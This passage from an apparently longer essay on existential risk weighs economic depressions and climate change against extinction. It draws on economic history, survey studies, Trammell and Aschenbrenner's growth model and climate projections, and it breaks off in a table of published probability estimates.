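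On these views, rich countries that emitted most of the greenhouse gases owe people who emitted very little both emissions cuts and help with adaptation, even if climate change could not end humanity. McLaughlin also notes that many Indigenous peoples have already lost lives, land and culture on a scale that others fear for humanity as a whole.

None of this makes a recoverable disaster worse than extinction, but it can change which one people should deal with first. It also doesn't consistently favour focusing on either economic catastrophe or climate risk. A global depression would bring hunger back to poor countries that did nothing to cause it, so a duty to the present poor is a reason to prevent depressions as well as climate damage.

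A supporter of the total view can answer that the stakes are too unequal for these duties to decide the matter. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost only 14 cents per life saved, counting future lives. Thorstad concedes that many moral objections are hard to sustain if estimates like that are right, which is one reason he disputes them. But justice may limit what people can do with their money instead of being one more good to weigh. For example, someone who owes you $100 can't refuse to pay because a charity would do more good with it.

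### How ordinary people judge Parfit's comparison

Schubert and colleagues tested a version of the comparison in which a catastrophe kills either 80% or 100% of people. They first asked participants to rank these outcomes and "no catastrophe" from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Choosing the second meant they found extinction uniquely bad.

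The researchers tested 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students, and randomly assigned them to different versions of the question. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking:

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not tested |
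| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Survivors go on to a very long, excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The differences from the basic question were statistically significant except for sterilisation in the United States. The researchers also surveyed 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. Of these, 86% found extinction uniquely bad on the basic question, and 95% did when they read about the excellent future.

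Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The reminder supports this, since it roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed after reading it, so neglect can't be the whole explanation. A guarantee that the future would be long and wonderful changed most people's minds, but nobody can give that guarantee in real life.

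People may think extinction would be very bad without making its prevention a top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues. On average, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a separate sample of 185 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%, but the median participant thought the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction should be society's top priority. In a sample of 143 people in China, the figures were 15% and 40%.

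The wording of the question mattered a great deal. In the sample of 185, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority when the question mentioned no alternatives. In a further study, Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning and told them to use it. The trained participants gave reducing extinction risk no higher priority than untrained participants did. This may be because many people put relieving present suffering ahead of safeguarding humanity's future, whatever the expected values, though the researchers did not test this explanation in detail.

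## How bad are economic catastrophes, and can their damage become permanent?

The earlier comparisons used a hypothetical depression in which output halved for ten years and then recovered. Real economic catastrophes have usually been shallower, but their effects have lasted much longer.

### The record since 1870

In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) assembled long-run national accounts to identify disasters, which they defined as falls of at least 10% in GDP or consumer spending per person from peak to trough. They found 152 such falls in GDP across 36 countries between 1870 and 2006. The average fall was 21% and lasted about three and a half years. A country had roughly a 3.5% chance each year of entering a disaster. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one disaster over 30 years would be about two in three.

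Their breakdown by period shows how much of the damage came with war:

| Period | Falls of 10% or more | Average fall | Deepest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | 45 | 16% | Greece, 42% |
| First World War | 27 | 21% | Belgium, 48% |
| 1920s | 15 | 18% | Singapore, 39% |
| Great Depression | 22 | 22% | Singapore, 41% |
| Second World War | 25 | 36% | Germany, 74% |
| After the Second World War | 30 | 17% | Singapore, 34% |

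These counts cover 39 countries, including three that Barro and Ursúa left out of their averages because of gaps in the data. The table omits five falls from the later 1930s.

Output per person fell by half or more in only eight cases, all in the Second World War. In the Great Depression, it fell by 29% in the United States and 35% in Canada. A depression that halved output worldwide would therefore be deeper and far more widespread than any peacetime fall on the list.

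The 3.5% figure applies to one country at a time, but disasters come in clusters. There have been three big clusters since 1870: the two world wars and the Great Depression. That is about one worldwide disaster every 46 years over a 137-year period, but three events are too few for a reliable estimate, and none of them halved world output.

The data probably understate the worst cases, because statisticians often stop collecting figures when an economy or a state falls apart. Malaysia and Singapore have no GDP figures for much of the 1940s. Barro and Ursúa had not finished their Russian series, so their sample includes neither the revolution of 1917 nor the Soviet collapse.

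GDP is also an imperfect guide to living standards. British GDP rose during both world wars because of military production, while consumer spending per person fell by 17% each time. American GDP fell by 16% when the army demobilised after 1945, but consumer spending held up. Figures per person can also hide deaths. If a war kills half the population and halves output, output per person stays the same.

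### Regaining a level and regaining a path

Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, tracked income per person through 100 systemic banking crises, which threaten a country's whole banking system. They found that income took an average of eight years to regain its earlier peak, with a median of six and a half. In 45% of the crises, the economy shrank again after it had begun to recover. Losses and recovery times varied widely between countries. British income fell by 2% in the crisis of 1866 and regained its peak within two years, while Australian income fell by 28% in the crisis of 1893 and took 20 years to regain its peak.

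A country whose income has returned to its pre-crisis peak is still below its old growth path. If income normally grows by 2% a year, a country that takes eight years to regain its peak is 15% below that path. To close the gap within another ten years, it would have to grow by about 3.6% a year.

Such rapid catch-up growth seems to be unusual. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found that output losses from financial crises were highly persistent, with no significant rebound. Output did partly rebound after civil wars. The IMF's *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018) gives the size of the lasting losses in a sample of 190 countries:

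- 5% of output after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency
- 10% after a banking crisis
- 15% after both at once

*Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) found more recovery. Using more than 100 years of consumer spending data from 24 countries, it estimated that a typical disaster lasted about six years and cut consumption by 27%, and that about half of that loss (14%) was permanent. The sample includes the world wars, which may explain some of the difference. People can rebuild a bombed factory fairly quickly if they still know how to run it, and the partial rebound Cerra and Saxena found after civil wars fits this explanation.

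*Recovery from economic disasters* (Ćorić and Škrabić Perić, 2024) covers the longest period, with 180 disasters in 38 countries over two centuries. In the first few years, output fell to more than 26% below the estimated level it would have reached without the disaster. It was still 20% below after 20 years, and the gap took more than 50 years to close. In members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, the gap was 13% after 20 years and statistically indistinguishable from zero after about 35. In the other countries, it was still 28% after 20 years.

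Most of the loss therefore comes after the slump ends. A 21% fall spread evenly over three and a half years loses less than half a year's output. If output then stays 22% below its pre-slump path for 20 years, and the gap closes steadily over the next 30, the total loss is more than seven years' output. That exceeds the five years' output lost in the hypothetical depression, which was assumed to leave no lasting gap.

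### What economists mean by "permanent"

When economists call these losses permanent, they usually mean that output shows no sign of returning to its old path during the decades their data cover. This is much weaker than the permanence that makes a catastrophe existential.

Even on the total view, a permanent 15% loss of output would be as bad as a 15% chance of extinction only if each year's value were proportional to its output. It probably isn't, since an extra dollar matters less to richer people. And two centuries of data can't show that such a loss would last for a million years.

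There are also reasons to expect such gaps to close. A country that has fallen behind can copy technology from countries that haven't. And if growth eventually slows everywhere as economies approach physical limits, an economy that is ten years behind will still reach the same level. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić's results suggest that the gap closes, although over 50 years it is hard to separate the effects of one disaster from those of everything else that happens to a country.

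The United States has been unusually good at returning to its earlier growth path. Barro and Ursúa point out that its GDP after 1950 was roughly where it would have been if it had kept growing at its pre-1914 rate. They found almost no other country where this was true. People who generalise from American history, in which even the Great Depression left no visible mark on long-run output, will therefore be too optimistic about other countries.

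### How many people die

A fall in output doesn't kill people at any fixed rate, and Americans lived longer in the worst years of the Great Depression. *Life and death during the Great Depression*, by Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, found that between 1920 and 1940 mortality tended to peak when the economy was booming, as in 1923, 1926, 1929 and 1936–37. It fell during the recessions of 1921, 1930–33 and 1938. Life expectancy rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 a few years later. Suicides increased, but they made up less than 2% of deaths.

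It is less clear that the Depression caused the improvement. Stuckler, Meissner, Fishback and colleagues (2011) examined 30 causes of death in 114 American cities between 1929 and 1937, and compared places by how badly the banking crises hit them. They concluded that the Depression did not significantly improve life expectancy, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA*. They suggested that the New Deal (President Roosevelt's programme of relief and public works) and Prohibition (the national ban on alcohol) may have protected people. Still, both studies found no general mortality crisis, even though output per person fell by 29%.

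Russia's output fell by roughly 40% during the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse. *Causes of Declining Life Expectancy in Russia* (Notzon et al., 1998) found that men's life expectancy fell from 63.8 years in 1990 to 57.7 in 1994, and women's from 74.4 to 71.2. Most of the additional deaths were among people of working age. Heart disease, strokes and injuries accounted for about two thirds of the decline in life expectancy.

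Researchers disagree about how much of this the economic collapse caused. Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) blamed rapid mass privatisation, in which many people lost their jobs along with the healthcare and housing their employers had provided. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013) attributed a large share to alcohol. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking had reduced deaths in the late 1980s, and deaths would have risen again when it ended even if the economy had been healthy.

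These cases suggest that institutions and habits matter at least as much as the size of the fall. The comparison is imperfect, because Russians lost their state and economic system along with their incomes, while Americans kept both. Neither country was poor enough for the fall in output itself to cause mass starvation. In a country where many people already spend most of their income on food, a 30% fall could kill far more people.

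### What no country has been through

No one has seen a deep collapse in every major economy at once, with no outside help.

The countries that suffered the most severe economic collapses on record all had some outside help. After the Second World War, West Germany and Japan received American aid, and they could sell to American customers, buy foreign machinery and copy foreign methods. This was possible partly because American output had grown strongly during the war. Russians in the 1990s could import food and medicine, and many left for countries that were doing better.

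If every economy collapsed together, there would be no healthy economy to lend money, buy exports or take in migrants. A power station might stay shut because the foreign factory that made its spare parts had closed too. Severe warming could cause such a simultaneous shock. The closest precedent is the Great Depression, but it was much shallower, and some economies, including Britain's, shrank by less than 10%.

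Selection bias is also a problem, because Barro and Ursúa could only include countries with good enough records from before the First World War to the present. That excludes any society that disintegrated so badly that nobody kept accounts, so the sample will tend to overrepresent countries that recovered.

National recoveries are therefore good evidence that people can rebuild an economy while much of the world economy is still functioning. They are weaker evidence that people could recover from a worldwide collapse, and weaker still if industry is lost.

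### Can a depression lead to something worse?

An economic catastrophe could do lasting damage even if the economy recovers completely, because it could be a risk factor for an existential catastrophe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a depression raises the chance of war between nuclear powers by two percentage points, and that such a war has a 1% chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential. The depression adds 1 in 5,000 to existential risk. That added risk is 40,000 times as bad as losing five years' worth of value if the future would otherwise last a billion years, but only one-fiftieth as bad if it would last 500 years. For anyone who expects a long future, the main reason to prevent depressions is therefore the existential risk they might add.

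The usual historical example is Germany. The Nazi Party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, before the Depression, and 37% in July 1932, when more than five million Germans were out of work. Several studies have compared places within Germany to test whether hardship caused the change:

- Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, used voting data from about 1,000 districts. The Nazis did better where people suffered more from spending cuts and tax increases.
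- Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, studied the failure of Danatbank, a large bank, in 1931. Nazi votes rose more in places that depended on it, particularly where there was a history of antisemitism.
- King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, found that unemployed people tended to turn to the Communists. The Nazis gained more from shopkeepers, small farmers and others whom the Depression had hurt but who were less likely to lose their jobs.

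Together, these findings are good evidence that the Depression, and the government's response to it, won votes for the Nazis. They can't show that Hitler would have failed without the Depression. The party's share of the vote had already fallen to 33% by November 1932, and Hitler became chancellor two months later because President Hindenburg appointed him.

The effect of depressions also varied between countries. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) compared elections across countries and found that long slumps increased support for the extreme right. The effect was greatest in countries that were new to democracy, already had extremist parties, and made it easy for small parties to enter parliament.

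GDP per person fell by at least 10% during the Great Depression in nine of the OECD countries that Barro and Ursúa studied. Three of the nine (Austria, Germany and Spain) lost their democracies during the 1930s without a foreign conquest, and all three had been democracies for less than 20 years. GDP per person fell further in Canada than in any of the three, but Canada remained a democracy. Nine countries are too few to estimate a probability, but they suggest that a depression is more dangerous where institutions are already weak.

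The link from extremism to war is harder to test. Hitler's government started the Second World War in Europe, so the Depression probably contributed to a war that killed tens of millions of people. But most slumps, including the one that followed the 2008 financial crisis, have not led to a war between great powers. Wars and economic disasters are also correlated largely because wars cause economic disasters, including the deepest falls in output.

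Humanity survived that war and rebuilt. A similar chain of events today could involve governments with nuclear weapons, which nobody had in 1939. The 1930s are therefore a reason to take economic crisis seriously as a risk factor, but we can't estimate from them how often such a crisis would lead to an existential catastrophe.

### Is stagnation dangerous?

Slow growth could also raise existential risk without causing a war. Aschenbrenner argued in an early draft that people may be living through a "time of perils" because they are not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In that case, even a short period of stagnation could reduce humanity's chance of a long future.

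Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, developed this into a new model. They begin with the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe per year, and assume that it depends on how advanced technology is. If X is the hazard rate added up over all future years, the chance that humanity avoids such a catastrophe forever is

e^(−X).

Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if X, the hazard rate summed over all future time, is finite. This requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough. If technology stops advancing while there is still some danger, the hazard rate never falls, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

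X can also be calculated by multiplying the hazard rate at each level of technology by the time people spend at that level, then adding the results. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, including the dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again.

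### Safety as a luxury

None of this explains why advanced technology would become safe. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = k × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume, x is the share of this that they do consume, and k is a constant. In their example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling A on its own doubles the hazard. But if people keep their consumption at the old level and spend the whole gain on safety, x halves, which divides the hazard by four. Overall, they are twice as advanced and half as likely to destroy themselves.

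As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so they buy more safety. The hazard rises while they are poor and falls once they are rich. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows it.

The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, measured by the same η as in the Ramsey equation. In the model, the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting survival only if η is above 1. Otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, and many economists put η above 1.

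In their simulation, technology advances by 2% a year, and the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of survival from now on is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the timing of the peak for illustration, so these figures are not a forecast.

The same simulation shows why it matters whether a depression is temporary. Suppose that A falls by a fifth:

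| What happens next | Change in cumulative risk, X | Change in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| A returns to its old path after ten years | Falls by about 0.002 | Rises by about 0.1 percentage points |
| A grows at its old rate but never catches up | Rises by about 0.01 | Falls by about 0.6 percentage points |

In the first row, people spend ten years with less dangerous technology and then carry on as before. In the second, they must repeat about 11 years of progress while the hazard is high. The second case destroys about 1% of the future's expected value, roughly a million times what an 11-year delay alone would remove from a billion-year future. If the model is right, the dangerous part of a depression is the failure to regain the old trend, which Cerra and Saxena found after financial crises.

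But the model uses a single quantity, A, for both wealth and technology, and a depression makes people poorer without making them forget how to build nuclear weapons or engineer viruses. They would have less to spend on safety while facing many of the same dangers, so a temporary depression might raise the risk instead of lowering it. On the other hand, a permanent loss of income wouldn't necessarily force people to repeat 11 years of research.

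### The case for slower growth

Slower growth could make people safer if it delayed dangerous technology more than it delayed protection against it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on economic growth. Speeding up technology then makes a catastrophe certain, because the dangers grow faster than the protection. If diplomacy and safety research continued through a depression while dangerous research slowed, there would be more time to develop protection before dangerous technology arrived.

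Much also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. If doing many at once makes each one more dangerous, faster growth is riskier. Stopping altogether would be safest if experiments were the only danger.

Existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, are also dangerous. In a new version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, this rate remains positive as long as existing technology poses any risk. But it could be lower than today's growth rate, so this doesn't show that every slowdown is dangerous.

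A commenter in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argued that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high. Suppose stopping growth now would leave a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction each year, so that humanity would last 10,000 years on average, while continuing carries a 50% chance of extinction soon. Continuing is much better if the survivors' annual risk then falls to 1 in a million, which gives an expected 500,000 years, but worse if it settles at 1 in 1,000, which gives only 500. The argument for growth therefore depends on the future becoming very safe, which Thorstad doubts.

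It may also need growth to continue for an extremely long time. With the simulation's values, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula implies that technology must grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of lasting survival. Exponential growth is fast enough, but it can't continue for many thousands of years if physical limits exist. Growth with the cube of time, which Ord thinks more plausible for the value of a civilisation spreading through space, would be too slow.

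The hardest assumption to accept is that governments will choose the right amount of safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous technology because they fear their rivals.

The history of the atomic bomb supports this objection. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, nine years after the Depression began. The United States tested a bomb less than seven years later, largely because its leaders feared that Germany would build one first. The Depression did not prevent the discovery, and it may have helped cause the war that made governments want the weapon.

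## Could climate change end humanity or most life?

A depression could threaten humanity's survival only by leading to something else, such as a nuclear war. Climate change could threaten it indirectly too, but it might also kill people directly, by making the planet too hot for them or their crops. Both climate dangers depend on how much the planet warms.

### Where warming is heading

If governments keep their current policies, the world will be about 2.8°C warmer in 2100 than before the Industrial Revolution, or 2.6°C warmer if they also meet their latest pledges in full. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) attributes these figures to the October 2026 *Emissions Gap Report* from UNEP, the UN's environment agency. UNEP also says that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C. Every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak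 warming, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

UNEP's headline figure is usually a level that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below, so the central estimate is a little lower. In 2025, when the headline for current policies was also 2.8°C, Skeptical Science's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025) listed UNEP's central estimate as 2.6°C. Estimates from other studies that year ranged from 2.4°C to 2.9°C.

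For human survival, the unlikely hot outcomes matter more than the central one. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the newest emissions scenarios through a simple climate model 841 times, varying how strongly the climate and the carbon cycle respond:

| | Current policies continue | Governments roll policies back |
|---|---|---|
| Median warming in 2100 | 2.9°C | 3.3°C |
| 5–95% range in 2100 | 2.2–3.9°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
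| Chance of passing 4°C by 2100 | About 3% | More than 5% |
| Chance of passing 4°C by 2150 | About 25% | About 60% |

Each column assumes a fixed path for emissions. In *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) let emissions vary as well, using experts' judgements about population, economic growth and energy use. Their median estimate of warming by 2100 was 2.8°C, with a 5–95% range of 1.7°C to 4.2°C, which implies a slightly greater than 5% chance of passing 4°C this century.

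Warming of 6°C by 2100 is far outside all these ranges. John Halstead, who wrote a report on climate change as research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), put the chance of 6°C on current policies at well below 1% and noted that it had once seemed to be more than 10%. Warming of 6°C is harder to rule out in later centuries, because the planet keeps warming as long as people add carbon dioxide to the air. Hausfather's model runs give a 20% chance of passing 5°C by 2150 if governments roll back their climate policies.

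The outlook has improved partly because researchers have dropped the most extreme scenario. For over a decade, many studies of climate damage used RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, in which warming reached 4.6–4.9°C by 2100. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, who designed the replacement scenarios, write in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) that such high emissions "have become implausible". Renewable energy is now cheap, most big emitters have some climate policy, and emissions have grown more slowly than the old scenario assumed. The highest new scenario has about half as much carbon dioxide as the old one.

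Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) point out in *On the death of RCP8.5* that this older scenario, which assumed a fivefold increase in coal use, was always meant as a worst case. They attribute only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference in projected warming between RCP8.5 and current policies to real changes in policy and technology.

Warming could reach the level projected in the high-emissions scenario SSP5-8.5 even if human emissions don't, because a warmer planet can release more carbon and methane itself. Sarofim and colleagues put the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those of SSP5-8.5 at about 3 in 10,000. But they found a 0.5% chance that greenhouse gases and other influences will trap at least 8.5 watts per square metre by then, the level that gave the scenario its name. That chance rises to 7% by 2150 and 20% by 2300. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective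 judgement and give no probabilities for their scenarios. They also assume that climate damage doesn't disrupt the economies that produce the emissions, which is hardest to believe in the hottest scenarios.

### Lethal heat

People cool themselves mainly by sweating, and sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air. The usual measure of dangerous humid heat is the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. If it stays above 35°C for several hours, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water will overheat and die. In 2010, Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that some regions would begin to reach this limit at about 7°C of global warming. At 11°C or 12°C, these regions would include the places where most people now live.

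The true limit seems to be lower. In 2022, Daniel Vecellio and colleagues put healthy young volunteers in a hot, humid chamber and found that their body temperatures began to climb steadily at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C. Older people can tolerate less. Heat could kill huge numbers of people long before 7°C of warming, for example if a large city lost power during a heatwave.

Extreme heat would still not kill everyone. In *The Precipice*, Ord concluded that even with 20°C of warming, many coasts and some high ground would never cross the 35°C wet-bulb limit for human survival. A limit of 31°C would shrink those refuges, but heat alone would cause extinction only if it made all of them unliveable.

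### The failure of farming

Crops are more vulnerable than people because farmers can't cool their fields. Heat damages pollen, dries out soil and shortens the time grain has to fill. Andrew Hultgren and colleagues (2025) compared harvests and weather in more than 12,000 regions. They estimated that each degree of warming cuts world food production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of what people need, even after farmers adapt.

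At 3°C, that is a 13% loss. Extending the same linear trend to 10°C gives 44%, although nobody has data from such a world and the losses might accelerate. A loss on that scale could starve billions of people, especially if governments stopped exporting food. But it would not end farming, and ten million survivors could live on about 1/800 of the food that the world's 8 billion people eat now.

Halstead is more optimistic still. He cites projections in which people eat more on average than they do today, even at 4°C of warming, because better seeds and methods raise yields faster than heat reduces them. These projections assume that agricultural progress continues and that people can trade and afford food, and they would not apply after a collapse of industry. But extinction would require harvests to fail almost everywhere for years, including in cold regions that warming would make easier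 to farm, and fishing and other food sources to fail too.

### A runaway greenhouse

A runaway greenhouse effect would directly kill everyone and nearly all other life. Warm air holds more water vapour, and water vapour traps heat, so warming reinforces itself. The warming normally stops because a hotter planet also radiates more heat into space. But a very hot, humid atmosphere can release only a limited amount of heat. If the planet absorbs more energy from sunlight than this limit, it will keep warming until the oceans boil away.

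Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson reviewed the physics in 2012. They thought people probably couldn't start a full runaway greenhouse by adding carbon dioxide to the air, even in principle, but warned that scientists understood hot, steamy atmospheres poorly. Halstead says a runaway greenhouse would take at least 3,000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, about seven times today's concentration, and he thinks there is too little recoverable coal, oil and gas to reach that level.

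The most worrying result comes from Max Popp and colleagues (2016), who found a milder version of the process at only about 1,500 ppm of carbon dioxide. Their simulated climate jumped to an average sea surface temperature above 57°C, and lowering the carbon dioxide did not necessarily reverse the jump. But they simulated an idealised planet with no land. On the real Earth, carbon dioxide probably exceeded 1,000 ppm about 50 million years ago, when the sun was only about 0.5% dimmer, and no such jump occurred.

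Losing clouds could cause a smaller jump in warming at a lower CO2 concentration. Low clouds over subtropical oceans cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Tapio Schneider and colleagues (2019) simulated a patch of these clouds in detail and found that they broke up above about 1,200 ppm of CO2, which added some 8°C of warming. Halstead thought it plausible that hundreds of millions of people would die in such a world.

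By a rough calculation, even the highest new scenario would leave carbon dioxide far below 1,200 ppm in 2100. It takes about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to raise the concentration by 1 ppm, and about half of what people emit stays in the air. The scenario emits 3,820 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100, which would add about 245 ppm to today's level of nearly 430, for a total of about 675. Reaching 1,200 ppm would take 12,000 billion tonnes, nearly 300 years of emissions at the current rate. Burning all recoverable fossil fuels would emit about 11,000 billion tonnes, by the highest estimate Halstead cites. Fewer emissions would be needed to reach 1,200 ppm if warming reduced the share that forests and oceans absorb.

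### Tipping points and the hothouse

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if the temperature stops rising. For example, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster.

The world will probably cross some of these thresholds. Deutloff, Held and Lenton (2025) most conservatively estimated an average risk of 62% for crossing the several they studied under current policies, according to SciTechDaily's *Earth’s future at risk*. They also found that carbon from thawing permafrost and a dying Amazon rainforest would increase the danger only modestly. A chain reaction in which each tipping point sets off the next is therefore much less certain than crossing some of the thresholds.

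That chain reaction is the core of the "hothouse Earth" argument, which Will Steffen and colleagues made in 2018. They feared that warming of about 2°C might set off enough feedbacks to warm the planet by 4°C or 5°C over the following centuries, whatever people did about emissions. Sea levels would then eventually rise by 10 to 60 metres. The feedbacks they could quantify would add only about 0.5°C by 2100.

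William Ripple and colleagues renewed the argument in 2026. They say the thresholds are too uncertain for anyone to know where the point of no return lies, so a temporary overshoot could commit the planet to a hothouse that later emissions cuts would not undo. They consider this a strong reason for caution now. Their reasoning is a good argument for limiting the overshoot but a much weaker one for expecting human extinction, because a planet 5°C warmer would still have large areas where people could live and farm.

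Earth's past supports this distinction. About 56 million years ago, a surge of carbon warmed an already hot planet by 5°C or 6°C within several thousand years. Many species on the deep sea floor died out, but mammals spread and diversified, and the temperature eventually fell again. Halstead notes that the planet has been as much as 17°C warmer than today without a runaway greenhouse effect. The comparison has limits, since people now release carbon roughly ten times faster than it was released then, and they depend on power grids and imported grain, as ancient animals did not.

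The most dangerous tipping points may be those that disrupt rainfall rather than raise the global temperature. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north. Its collapse would chill Europe and probably weaken the monsoons that water crops in India and West Africa. Based on climate models, Halstead put the chance of a collapse at 1–5% at 4°C of warming, but said the models probably understate it. Later work suggests they do. In simulations that Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) extended beyond 2100, the deep circulation eventually shut down in 70% of runs with high emissions and 37% with moderate emissions. A shutdown could starve very large numbers of people, but it would hurt some regions far more than others.

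### Most life

Climate change could destroy most species without ending humanity, or the reverse. Only something like a runaway greenhouse effect would do both.

The worst known extinction happened 252 million years ago, at the end of the Permian period. Volcanoes in Siberia released enormous amounts of carbon, the planet warmed by roughly 10°C, and the oceans lost much of their oxygen. More than 80% of marine species disappeared. Haijun Song and colleagues (2021) compared temperature changes with extinctions over the past 450 million years and found that the major mass extinctions coincided with unusually fast changes of more than 5.2°C.

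Current policies would keep warming below that level this century. Mark Urban (2024) combined 485 studies and estimated that climate change would put about 5% of species at risk of extinction at 2.7°C of warming and about 30% at 5.4°C. Justin Penn and Curtis Deutsch (2022) found that if emissions kept accelerating, the oceans could lose species on the scale of past mass extinctions by 2300. Their scenario assumed the very high emissions that van Vuuren and colleagues now consider implausible.

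Even a loss of 30% would leave most species alive, and most living things could survive even if most species did not. Plants make up about 80% of the weight of life on Earth and bacteria make up most of the rest, and both survived the end-Permian mass extinction.

A mass extinction wouldn't necessarily wipe out humans. The species most at risk usually live in a small area or depend on a few foods. Humans live on every continent and can eat almost anything, but they depend on pollinating insects, fertile soil and fish, so losing other species could make famines worse. Halstead thinks there is minimal risk that ecological collapse would bring down world farming. Kemp, however, thinks researchers should assess climate change together with other ecological damage, because people will face both at once.

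### War, famine and compounding shocks

People who think climate change could end humanity usually have an indirect route in mind, in which warming ruins harvests, hungry people rebel or flee, governments blame each other, and two of them fight a nuclear war. Kemp cites estimates that a full-scale nuclear war could kill more than five billion people, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail.

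There is some evidence for the first links in this chain. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2019) questioned 11 experts who had disagreed in print about climate and conflict. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They thought poverty, weak government and a history of violence mattered more. They estimated a 26% chance that 4°C of warming would substantially increase conflict risk.

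But civil wars don't threaten humanity's survival, and there is very little research on whether climate change makes wars between great powers more likely. Halstead struggles to see how climate change could be an important cause of war between the United States and either Russia or China. He thinks it could play a larger part in a war between India and Pakistan, or India and China, but expects other disputes to matter more.

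As with a depression, much of the disagreement about indirect risk is over how much climate change raises the chance of such a war, and how likely the war is to ruin humanity's future for good. If we again assume a 1% chance that the war would do so, climate change must raise the chance of war by ten percentage points to create an existential risk of 1 in 1,000. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of a percentage point is enough. Researchers haven't measured either number and can't do so by experiment.

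Shocks can also combine, so tracing each one separately can miss some of the danger. Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described one example in 2013. Suppose governments hold temperatures down by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft must keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights, decades of postponed warming could arrive within a few years, while people were already struggling to survive. Together, the two disasters might destroy civilisation even if neither would do so alone.

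### What the probability estimates rest on

Few people have published a probability that climate change will end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects:

| Estimate | What it covers | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong (2015): 1 in 10,000 | Extinction or unrecovered collapse within 200 years | A review of the literature, then judgement |
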